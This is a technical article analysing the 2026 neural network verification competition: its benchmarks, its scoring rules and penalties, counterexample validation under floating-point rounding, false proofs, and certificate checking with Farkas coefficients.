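| ACAS Xu | advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | advice follows safety rules in given flight situations | 186 |
| ml4acopf | predicts settings for a power grid | violations of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance | 69 |
| LSNC-ReLU | controls a simulated drone | the system satisfies a stability condition in a region | 80 |
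| NN4Sys | predicts quantities for databases and video streaming | errors stay bounded, or larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 |
| Collins RUL | estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts | robustness, monotonicity or an expected output range | 62 |
| cGAN | generates images of a vehicle at a requested distance | the distance estimated from the image matches the request | 21 |
| YOLO | detects objects in images | at least one detection of the object survives | 72 |
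| SAT ReLU | encodes a logical formula | the formula has no solution | 100 |

The networks in these benchmarks are often simplified versions of what engineers would use. The YOLO proposers replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network. A learned database index normally consists of several networks, one of which chooses which others to run, so the NN4Sys proposers trained a single larger network instead. The power-grid proposers admit that their changes to the electrical load do not exactly follow physical laws.

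The proposer of the SAT ReLU benchmark generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, then translated them into networks using a construction inspired by Reluplex's NP-completeness proof. The benchmark has no practical application, but it can reveal bugs in verifiers because the right answers are known in advance.

### Choosing instances that are hard enough

Proposers filter randomly chosen images because many are quick to prove robust and some are quick to attack, which often makes them poor test problems. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. It kept some images with known counterexamples, around 18%, to help expose tools that produce false proofs.

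The results of SuperSimple, the minimal tool that tries PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, show the effect of this filter. Among the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other tool, but proved no instances robust, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a malware-detection benchmark, by contrast, SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 instances. Konstantin Kaulen wrote the tool partly to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish good verifiers from one another.

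His own benchmark selects hard instances even more deliberately. It draws on the 60,000 proof attempts described in the section on training. For each of the six networks, Kaulen picked

- two instances that took up to 10 seconds,
- two that took between 10 and 100 seconds,
- three that took between 100 and 1,000 seconds,
- three that timed out.

Timeouts made up 5% of the original problems but 30% of the benchmark. The competition also allowed only six minutes per instance on average. On the same networks, α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the original problems but 63% of the benchmark.

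Filters can also remove instances that have counterexamples. The ml4acopf proposers adjusted the perturbation size and the tolerance until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded easily. The α,β-CROWN team warns that its vision-transformer benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers because it mostly excludes instances with counterexamples. In 2026, ACT answered unsat on all 200 instances of that benchmark, while no other tool proved more than 123. All 200 answers counted as correct because nobody produced a counterexample.

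### Ten points for a correct answer, minus 150 for an incorrect one

For each benchmark, a tool earns

points = 10 × correct answers − 150 × incorrect answers.

Proofs and counterexamples are worth the same, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" is worth nothing. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, under rules that the next section explains. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100:

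benchmark score = 100 × points / highest points of any tool.

A tool's overall score in a track is the sum of its benchmark scores. If its points on a benchmark are negative, it scores 0 there. On safeNLP in 2026, this had a large effect on three tools:

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Points | Score | Score without the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,080 | 0 | 10,800 | 100 | 100 |
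| nnenum | 841 | 54 | 310 | 2.9 | 77.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 963 | 86 | −3,270 | 0 | 89.2 |
| Agate | 162 | 661 | −97,530 | 0 | 15.0 |

The tool nnenum earned 8,410 points for 841 correct answers and lost 8,100 for 54 incorrect ones, which left it with 310 points, or 2.9% of the maximum. Three more errors would have reduced its score to 0, and any errors after that would have had no effect, because a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below 0. Agate and NeuralSAT both scored 0, although Agate gave over seven times as many incorrect answers. Agate's developer reports a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

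A tool loses far more points for an incorrect answer on a small benchmark. On safeNLP, it loses 150 of 10,800 possible points, or 1.4 after scaling. On VGG-16, which has 18 instances, it would lose 83 scaled points. Correct answers are also worth more on small benchmarks, because every benchmark counts equally. In 2026, one of the 12 instances in cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, was worth 8.3 points, 90 times as much as one safeNLP instance.

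Scaling also makes each tool's score depend on the other tools' results. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one incorrect one, for 440 points. Vibecheck gave 53 correct answers and no incorrect ones, for 530 points. After scaling, Vibecheck scored 100 and α,β-CROWN scored 83. If α,β-CROWN had answered "unknown" on the instance it got wrong, it would have scored 100 and Vibecheck about 90.

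The formula determines when it pays to guess. Suppose a tool believes that its answer is correct with probability p. Answering gains 10 points with probability p and loses 150 otherwise, so on average it gains points if

10p > 150(1 − p), that is, if p > 15/16, or about 94%.

A tool can therefore do well with answers that are very likely, but not guaranteed, to be right. SobolBox, for example, samples and optimises the network's outputs, and answers unsat if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In the regular track, SobolBox gave 559 correct answers and 2 incorrect ones, so it was right far more often than the formula requires.

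In 2026, a program that always answered unsat, without reading the network, would have scored about 475 in total, more than SobolBox's 450.8. It would have scored 100 on each of NN4Sys, VGG-16, the vision transformers and YOLO, where no tool produced a valid counterexample, and 73 on LinearizeNN, where 59 of the 60 properties hold. On everything else it would have scored close to zero, but never less than zero. If negative scores counted in full, its total would have been far below zero.

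The scoring also gives teams a strong incentive to support as many benchmarks as possible. Bright, a new tool that handles only common kinds of ReLU network, averaged 91 on the eleven regular benchmarks it entered but scored nothing on the other thirteen. FastBATLLNN, which competed in 2022 and 2023, verifies only one special family of networks, so it could enter just one benchmark and earn at most 100 points overall. Brix and colleagues defend this incentive because it encourages methods that carry over easily to new problems, but they suspect that the work of supporting so many benchmarks discourages new teams.

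### How the scoring has changed

The organisers have changed the rules twice since they began to score the tools.

| Edition | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Bonus for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10, or 1 for an easy counterexample | −100 | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the next |
| 2022 | 10 | −100 | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the next |
| 2023 to 2026 | 10 | −150 | none |

Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, record the most recent changes. Ignoring the old speed bonus, the higher penalty means a tool must now be 94% confident, up from 91%, before answering raises its expected score. With the bonus gone, a proof that takes one second scores the same as one that takes the full time limit. The start-up correction now affects only whether a tool finishes in time. In the first two scored editions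 it could also affect who got the bonus, although the organisers treated running times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal and counted anything under a second as one second.

The rule that easy counterexamples earn one point applied only in 2021. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* defines them as those that random tests or a simple attack can find. Dropping the rule made attacks much more valuable. On safeNLP in 2026, SuperSimple found all 662 known counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs, and scored 76.2. It would have scored 47 if each counterexample had been worth one point.

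## Finding and checking counterexamples

In the regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, 1,182 of them (37%) by finding counterexamples and the other 1,982 by proof. SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples using only PGD, found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs.

Each total includes 662 counterexamples from the sentence benchmark safeNLP. Without them, SuperSimple found 345 and α,β-CROWN found 520. Most of that gap comes from eight benchmarks on which SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 146. Ladner and colleagues list no results for SuperSimple on six of the eight, so it may not have run properly on those networks. On the other twelve benchmarks, including safeNLP, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,036. Plain PGD is therefore enough for most false properties in the competition.

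Most verifiers run an attack to search for a counterexample before they try to prove a property, because a single bad input disproves a false property, whereas bounds never can, however tight they are. Without an attack, the verifier would keep splitting the problem until it happened to run the network on a bad input. On five ACAS Xu instances with counterexamples, α,β-CROWN finished in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, while its proofs on similar instances mostly took between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. If the property is true, the only loss is the time spent on the attack. Agate avoids this delay by running its attack and its bound propagation in parallel.

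### Restarts, sampling and the search tree

Restarts help if each run has a reasonable chance of success. If that chance is 1%, the probability that 1,000 independent runs all fail is about 0.004%, but if it is one in a million, the probability is 99.9%.

Sampling can replace gradients when a network has few inputs. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) uses samples to steer its search towards a violation. The search found most of the violations in ACAS Xu orders of magnitude faster than the verifiers nnenum and Neurify. For one property, it needed about 36 samples and 0.01 seconds on one network, but nearly 70,000 samples and 19 seconds on another, where it still failed in 4 of 100 runs.

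Results for NNV, which starts by sampling at random, and its successor n2v, which uses PGD, suggest how the number of inputs matters.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Counterexamples, NNV | Counterexamples, n2v | Most by any tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 12 | 32 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 10 | 35 | 39 |

NNV did better with five inputs and much worse with thousands. (The comparison is rough, because NNV's exact star-set analysis can also produce counterexamples.)

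Branch and bound can direct an attack to points that gradient-based search misses. On the small two-input network with A at 1.5, PGD gets stuck in the left-hand quarter of the square. But CROWN's lower bound on the margin, −0.5 − x1, decreases as x1 increases even there, so minimizing it leads to the counterexamples on the edge x1 = 1. Each split gives a new bound and therefore a new point, which can be tested as a counterexample or used to start PGD.

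The verifier can also choose which part of the tree to search first. Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues study this choice in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, which the developers of ACT cite as a basis for its search. ACT also draws on "eager falsification", which changes the order in which a verifier tries the rival classes. If there are nine rivals and the verifier finds a counterexample for the first, it can skip the other eight.

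### Making other properties attackable

Standard attacks try to change a label, but many properties do not concern labels. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (2021), give the example of DroNet, which steers a drone. From a 200 × 200 pixel image, it predicts a steering angle and the probability of a collision. The property requires the angle to stay between −5 and 5 degrees whenever this probability is at most 0.1. The verifiers of the time either failed to run on DroNet or could not finish in a reasonable time.

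Their method, DNNF, turns such a property into robustness problems by building new networks around the original one:

1. Negate the property and split it into cases. A violation has a collision probability of at most 0.1 and an angle either below −5 or above 5, which makes two cases. Each becomes a separate problem.
2. Add a layer in front that converts values between 0 and 1 into the permitted range of each input, so that every attack can work in the same box.
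3. Carry the inputs past the original network to its end, in case some conditions involve them.
4. Add one ReLU for each condition. It returns the amount by which the condition fails, or zero if the condition holds.
5. Use the sum of these amounts as the first score of the new network, and zero as the second.

The new network is "robust" if the first score always stays above the second. In the case that requires an angle above 5 degrees, an image that gives a collision probability of 0.3 and an angle of 4 degrees misses the two conditions by 0.2 and 1, so the first score is 1.2. PGD can lower this score step by step. An image that gives a probability of 0.08 and an angle of 6 degrees brings it to zero. The two scores are then tied, so the image is a counterexample to the original property.

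The sum gives one degree of steering the same weight as the full probability range from 0 to 1. This may make the attack focus on the steering angle, but it does not affect which inputs count as violations.

DNNF requires the conditions to be linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses DNNF to run PGD and three other attacks on networks built from data. Shriver's own 2026 entry, Agate, uses a similar construction but combines all the cases into a single network.

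### SobolBox's search without gradients

SobolBox treats the network as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. It spreads sample points evenly over the input box using a Sobol sequence, and stops if any of them violates the property. Otherwise, it starts from the samples with the most extreme outputs and tries to push those outputs further. One optimiser moves a swarm of points around the whole box, and another, L-BFGS-B, improves a single point locally. SobolBox then searches for violations near the best points. If it finds none, it passes the range of outputs it has found to Z3, a logic solver. If no violation fits within that range, SobolBox returns unsat.

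Unlike bound propagation, sampling and optimisation can miss the most extreme outputs. The true range may be wider than the one they find, so their answer is not a proof.

This can go wrong, for example, with a network that has one input x between 0 and 1. Its output is 0.5·x plus a triangular spike of height 2 between x = 0.336 and x = 0.338, which three ReLUs can produce. The property is that the output stays below 1, and it fails at the tip of the spike, where the output is about 2.17.

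Das (2025), in *BoxRL-NNV*, describes an earlier tool by SobolBox's developer that draws 20 samples per input variable. With one input, it would place one sample in each of 20 slices of width 0.05. The spike takes up 4% of its slice, so a sample lands on it in about one run in 25. In the other runs, the most promising sample is the one nearest x = 1. The optimiser climbs from there to an output of 0.5 and stops, and the tool reports that the property holds. (SobolBox's wider search would be more likely to find the spike, but no finite number of samples can exclude a narrower one.)

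On benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a different search from its usual one and never returns "unsat". It returns "unknown" if a network has more than 21,201 inputs, the limit of its Sobol sequence.

### Why one run may not settle the matter

Checking a counterexample means running the network on it, but computers round after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. If a positive number is smaller than half that gap, adding it to 1 gives 1 again.

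Suppose class A scores exactly this next number, and class B's score is the sum of 1 and a few tiny terms. A tie counts as a violation.

| Terms added to 1 | B's exact score | B's score if the machine starts with 1 | B's score if it adds the tiny terms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| two of 0.00000004 | 1.00000008 | 1 | 1.00000012 |
| three of 0.00000005 | 1.00000015 | 1 | 1.00000012 |

A machine that starts with 1 loses every tiny term and finds no violation in either row, while one that adds the tiny terms first finds a tie in both rows, which counts as a violation. In exact arithmetic, only the second row is a violation, so each order gives the wrong answer for one row.

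Real networks add up thousands of terms, and processors and software libraries split up the sum differently, so their results can differ slightly. The difference matters only when two scores are nearly equal, but verifiers can easily produce such cases. For example, a linear programming solver typically returns a point where some constraints hold with exact equality. If A scores 1.5 in the small network, the solver might return the point (0.75, 0), where B also scores exactly 1.5.

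### The 2025 dispute

While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues write that they had not seen this in earlier editions. They therefore calculated two sets of scores. One required an exact violation when the organisers reran the network on the input, and the other allowed a tolerance of 0.000001 on the property.

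| Tool | Score, exact | Score, with tolerance | Incorrect answers, exact | Incorrect answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The official ranking used the exact scores. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that this choice only swapped NNV and nnenum, which held fifth and sixth place.

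The effect on individual answers was much larger. With the tolerance, 433 unsat answers changed from correct to incorrect, 382 of them from SobolBox. Accepting one more counterexample can make every unsat answer on that instance incorrect. Some of those 433 answers may still be right, because a counterexample that needs the tolerance does not prove that the property fails. Oddly, the number of correct counterexamples stayed the same for every tool, and Kaulen and colleagues do not explain why.

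### The 2026 rule

A tolerance can make two contradictory answers both count as correct. Suppose A scores 2.00005 in the small network. B never exceeds 2 inside the ball, so the property holds and unsat is the right answer. But if another tool submits (1, 0), where B scores 2, an output tolerance of 0.0001 makes this count as a violation. An input tolerance causes the same problem if it admits (1.0001, 0), where B scores 2.0002 and beats A, although the point lies outside the ball. In both cases the organisers would be checking a slightly different property from the one the first tool proved.

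For 2026, the organisers treated inputs and outputs differently. They checked each counterexample as follows:

1. Take the input from the tool's file and ignore any outputs listed there.
2. Check the input against the original constraints, with no tolerance. The point (1.0001, 0) fails here.
3. Run the network on the input with fixed software: version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, on an ordinary processor.
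4. Check the resulting outputs against the original constraints. If they satisfy these exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered unsat is wrong.
5. If the outputs miss by at most 0.0001, put the counterexample in a separate category, "correct with tolerance". The tool avoids the penalty, but its answer can't make another tool's unsat answer wrong.

The point (1, 0) falls into the separate category, so the proof stands.

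Because the input check is strict, a tool that places a counterexample on the edge of the ball has to round inwards. If a property limits an input to at most 0.1, for example, rounding that limit to the nearest 32-bit floating-point number gives about 0.1000000015, which is slightly too large.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It stops a near miss from overturning a proof, but both tools may still earn points for contradictory answers. (The wording is unclear here: one sentence reserves the regular score for exact counterexamples, while another gives near misses full points.)

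The tolerance is also absolute. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes no label, but it shrinks a margin of 0.05 to 0.00005, which falls within the tolerance.

The fixed software also rounds, so its answer is not exact and it could misjudge either row of the table of tiny terms. The hardware can still vary, because the organisers run the check on the type of machine each team chose. Two teams could submit the same borderline input and have it checked on different processors. Ladner and colleagues concede that fixing the software makes results reproducible for the competition but cannot define validity independently of an implementation.

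Tools can avoid most of these problems by continuing the attack after the first violation. On the small network with A at 1.5, moving from (0.75, 0) to (1, 0) changes the margin from 0 to −0.5, far more than any rounding error. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that hold on all hardware, but that will not help when the worst violation in the ball is as small as a rounding error.

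## False proofs, floating-point error and proof checking

In VNN-COMP, a verifier that reports a proof outputs only the word "unsat". Organizers can detect a wrong "unsat" only if another tool submits a valid counterexample for the same instance. *DelBugV* (2023), a debugging tool for verifiers, uses the same test: when two verifiers disagree, it runs the network on the reported counterexample. If the counterexample is genuine, the verifier that reported a proof has a bug. Otherwise, the verifier that reported the counterexample has one.

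Both procedures need somebody to find a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues point out that there may be no known counterexample for hard instances, where no existing verifier can prove the property and no attack can break it. If a new tool reports a proof on such an instance, nobody can tell whether the tool has made a real advance or has a bug.

### Two hundred uncontradicted proofs

The 2026 results on the vision-transformer benchmark are an example of this, since no tool submitted a valid counterexample for any of its 200 instances.

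| Tool | Instances proved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 55.5 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 35.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5 |
| n2v | 20 | 10.0 |

ACT's published times are about one second per instance, regardless of how hard the other tools found it. On one instance, ACT took 1.2 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 55 seconds, and no other tool finished. On the much smaller ACAS Xu networks, ACT's times ranged from one second to 99, as expected from a search that keeps splitting hard problems. ACT was also far behind on image classifiers without attention layers, which are easier to bound. On CIFAR-100, it proved 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

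This suggests a bug but does not show that any of the 200 properties is false. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most of the images that PGD could attack successfully, so most or all of the remaining properties may well be true. α,β-CROWN's proofs support 123 of them. For the other 77, a failed attack is weak evidence, and ACT's answers add little because a program that always answered unsat would have produced the same 200 answers. Instead of a bug, ACT may have a fast bounding method that happens to suit these two small models. Ladner and colleagues list the result without discussing it.

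The scoring rule deducts 150 points for each false proof exposed by a valid counterexample. Five such counterexamples would have dropped ACT from first place on this benchmark, and thirteen would have reduced its score to zero. Without ACT's answers, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 on the benchmark and the other tools would have gained in proportion, but the overall ranking would not have changed.

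ACT's developers describe a check that can expose verifier bugs without a counterexample. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether every value lies within the verifier's computed bounds. Suppose a bug made a verifier compute an upper bound of 1 for h1 in the small two-input network. Running the network at (1, 1) gives h1 = 2, which exposes the bug even though the classifier is robust there. The developers do not say whether they applied this check to the transformers.

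### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench avoids the problem by using networks trained to contain planted counterexamples that attacks rarely find. Any claim to have verified an instance with a planted counterexample is false, even if no other tool finds the counterexample. Zhou and colleagues used the benchmark to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

The test can show that a verifier is unsound but not that it is sound, since a verifier that times out on every instance also passes. The verifiers' own attacks missed most of the planted counterexamples, so many false proofs on these networks would have earned ten points each under the competition's rules.

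For 2026, the α,β-CROWN team built a version with two networks and 60 instances.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN took less than a second for each proof, but at least 20 seconds for each counterexample, the reverse of the usual pattern. Its 45 counterexamples are a much better result than verifiers achieved in the original study, though the instances differ and the team knew how the benchmark worked. CORA and SuperSimple found none of the counterexamples, but they also made no false claims, which is what soundness requires.

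The organisers scored this benchmark like any other, using the counterexamples that tools submitted. They intend to explore scoring against known answers in future editions.

### Formulas with known answers

In SAT ReLU, the other test of this kind, each network encodes a logical formula. The proposer, Edoardo Manino, knew in advance whether each formula had a solution. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. The formula has a solution if and only if some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0.

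The gadgets from the NP-completeness proof fit this description. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause units ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3). The second output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables, and is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances. ACT, which reported a proof for every transformer instance, found all 50 solutions but proved only one of the 50 unsolvable formulas.

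SuperSimple was credited with 31 proofs and penalized 14 times, each time on a formula that has a solution. These results look suspicious because its method, bound propagation without splitting, should not be able to prove any of these instances. If every variable is 0.5, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause unit is zero and the first output is 1. In the real network, the second output is positive at this point, but the triangle relaxation allows ReLU(2x − 1) to be as large as 0.5, which cancels ReLU(x) and brings the second output down to 0. The relaxation therefore always contains a point that meets both conditions, whether or not the formula has a solution.

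If Manino's encoding works this way, SuperSimple's 31 correct answers did not come from valid bounds. Rounding could explain them, because the best possible lower bound on the second output is exactly 0, and an error that raises it to 0.00000001 produces an invalid proof. The program could also be wrongly accepting a bound of 0 as sufficient.

### False proofs and bad counterexamples

The competition's penalty count includes both false proofs and reported violations whose counterexamples are missing or invalid. A false proof may lead someone to trust an unsafe network, while the other fault wastes the user's time. Ladner and colleagues do not separate the two, but their detailed results allow some conclusions about the regular track.

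| Tool | Penalties | Where they fell and what probably went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks; a bug spoiled its counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench; unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP; unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU; probably false proofs |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu; unclear |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN; probably false proofs |
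| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU; unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench; bad counterexample |

No tool submitted a valid counterexample for the instance in question, so under the rules an answer of unsat would have counted as correct. α,β-CROWN must therefore have reported a violation without valid evidence. The same reasoning supports the explanation by Agate's developer. Agate received 18 penalties on the image-generation benchmark cGAN, but only 12 of the benchmark's instances have known counterexamples, so at least six of the penalties must be for bad counterexamples.

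SobolBox shows that an unsupported proof can earn points. Its developer says that its unsat answers are not sound, but it received credit for proving nine cGAN instances. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both proved eight, found counterexamples for twelve and left one open, so SobolBox's nine must include the open instance.

### Correct methods, rounded numbers

A verifier can give a false proof even if its method is mathematically correct, because it computes with rounded numbers. Exact verifiers often treat a case as proved when a linear programming solver reports that the constraints have no solution. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) warned that a solver using floating-point arithmetic may report this even when a solution exists.

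Large numbers make the problem worse. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near one billion are 64 apart, so adding a value x between 0 and 1 changes nothing. The expression (x + 1,000,000,000) − 1,000,000,000 therefore evaluates to 0, although it equals x in exact arithmetic. A verifier that computes its bounds this way will miss the effect of this expression on the output of a network that runs in 64-bit arithmetic.

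Researchers were exploiting floating-point errors in verifiers by 2021. Jia and Rinard searched near the limits of what a complete verifier had declared robust and found inputs that the network labelled differently when it was run. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. Zombori and colleagues used extreme weights to build networks with a backdoor that a complete verifier failed to detect.

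The standard remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, this gives x + 1,000,000,000 a range from 1,000,000,000 to 1,000,000,064, and the final result a range from 0 to 64. This range is loose but contains the true value. PyRAT is the only one of the thirteen tools in 2026 with a claim of floating-point soundness in the competition report, and the claim covers only its computations on ordinary processors. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT competed in 2025 on a machine without a graphics processor. In 2026 its team chose a machine with one, and PyRAT uses it for larger ReLU networks, so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 results.

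*No Soundness in the Real World* argues that even careful rounding does not guarantee anything about a deployed network, because bounds on the exact output may not contain the output that a particular machine computes. The sum from the previous section, 1 plus three terms of 0.00000005, is a small example. A verifier that adds the tiny terms first and rounds outwards gets a range from about 1.00000012 to 1.00000024, which contains the exact answer. A machine that starts with 1 and adds the tiny terms one at a time loses each of them to rounding and returns 1, which is outside that range. If the property required the sum to stay above 1, the proof would hold for exact arithmetic but not for that machine.

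*No Soundness in the Real World* tests verifiers on networks built to detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and to change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable. Ordinary networks have no such hidden mechanism, so these attacks show that proofs can fail, but not how often they fail by accident. The attacks matter most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier.

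Lower precision increases rounding errors. Some hardware runs networks in the 16-bit format BFloat16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. That gap is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an image.

### Verifying the code itself

One response is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested whether existing software verifiers can do this. These tools check C programs and model machine arithmetic bit by bit.

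Their simplest example is SoftSign, an activation function that returns x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, it never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it does:

| x | \|x\| + 1, as computed | SoftSign, as computed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

In the second row, the exact sum 16.00000286 lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the machine rounds it up. This makes the denominator grow too much, so the result falls. A verifier that reasons about exact numbers would correctly prove that SoftSign is monotonic, but the program violates this property.

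NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark by Manino and colleagues, contains 912 such verification problems, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answers are known from how the problems were built, from exhaustive testing or from other methods, so any false proof can be detected. One category translates logical formulas into ReLU networks, as in Manino's competition benchmark.

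Eight leading software verifiers gave correct answers on an average of 11% of the problems and incorrect ones on 3%, using the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the main competition for such tools. They gave no verdict on the other 86%. More than one in five of their verdicts were therefore wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

Manino and colleagues supplied the verifiers with explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh, but the results hardly improved. They did this because missing definitions could have been part of the problem. The C standard leaves the exact results of these functions to each implementation, and a verifier cannot reason precisely about a function without knowing how it rounds.

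According to Manino and colleagues, an earlier version of the benchmark had a dramatic effect on most of the tools between 2023 and 2024, while the release of version 2.0 in late 2025 has had a more moderate effect. SV-COMP has included the new benchmark since its 2026 edition. For now, users can choose between neural network verifiers, which handle large networks but usually ignore rounding, and software verifiers, which model rounding but cannot handle networks of useful size.

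### Checking the rules

Another way to gain confidence in a verifier is to prove that its bounding rules are correct. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, which does this automatically for rules written in the ConstraintFlow language. ProveSound represents a general network by symbols, so one proof covers every network within the procedure's limits. If a rule is wrong, ProveSound returns values that describe a network on which the rule fails.

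Suppose a programmer writes the upper line for an unstable ReLU as u·z/(u − l), forgetting to subtract l from z. For l = −2 and u = 2, the line has the value 1 at z = 2, but the ReLU returns 2, so the line is not a valid upper bound. However, a proof in ConstraintFlow applies only to the rule as written there, and the competition tools apply their rules in separately written code, often on graphics processors.

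### Certificates for individual proofs

A verifier can instead produce a certificate with each proof, which a separate and much simpler program checks. Bugs and rounding errors in the verifier then cannot cause a false proof to be accepted, because the checker will reject any invalid certificate.

For branch and bound with linear constraints, the certificate is based on Farkas' lemma. If a list of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply each by a non-negative number and add them to get an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. Those multipliers, called Farkas coefficients, are the certificate for one closed case, or leaf, of the search.

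Take the small network with A at 2.5. A counterexample needs h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5, and the earlier search closed three cases. In the first, z1 ≤ 0, so h1 is zero and h2 has to be at least 2.5. Written so that they all point the same way, the relevant inequalities are:

| Inequality | Reason | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −h2 ≤ −2.5 | B catches up with A | 1 |
| h2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1 | upper line for h2 | 1 |
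| x1 ≤ 1 | input box | 1/2 |
| −x2 ≤ 1 | input box | 1/2 |

Adding the multiplied inequalities cancels every variable and gives 0 ≤ −0.5. This is impossible, so this case contains no counterexample. The gap of 0.5 equals CROWN's lower bound on the margin for this case.

The proofs for the other two leaves are shorter. If both units are active, B's score is 2·x1, and adding −2·x1 ≤ −2.5 to twice x1 ≤ 1 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5. If only the first is active, B's score is x1 + x2, and adding −x1 − x2 ≤ −2.5 to x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives the same contradiction.

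The checker then has to confirm that the leaves cover the whole problem. It works through the tree of splits as follows:

1. At each split, check that the two branches cover every possibility, here z1 ≤ 0 and z1 ≥ 0.
2. At each leaf, check that every inequality comes from the network, the property, the splits on the way to that leaf or a bound with its own certificate.
3. Multiply the inequalities by their coefficients, add them up and check for a contradiction.

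The upper line for h2 is an example of a derived inequality that is valid only if −2 ≤ z2 ≤ 2, so the certificate must justify those limits too. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 gives z2 ≤ 2, and z2 ≥ −2 follows in the same way.

Checking requires only addition, multiplication and comparison, which a program can carry out with exact fractions. The coefficients themselves can be slightly wrong. If a solver returns 0.4999999 instead of 1/2 for x1 ≤ 1, the terms in x1 no longer cancel completely, and the sum becomes

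−0.0000001·x1 ≤ −0.5000001.

No x1 between −1 and 1 satisfies this, so the proof still holds. If the true margin were smaller than the leftover error, the checker would reject the certificate, and the verifier would have to find better coefficients.

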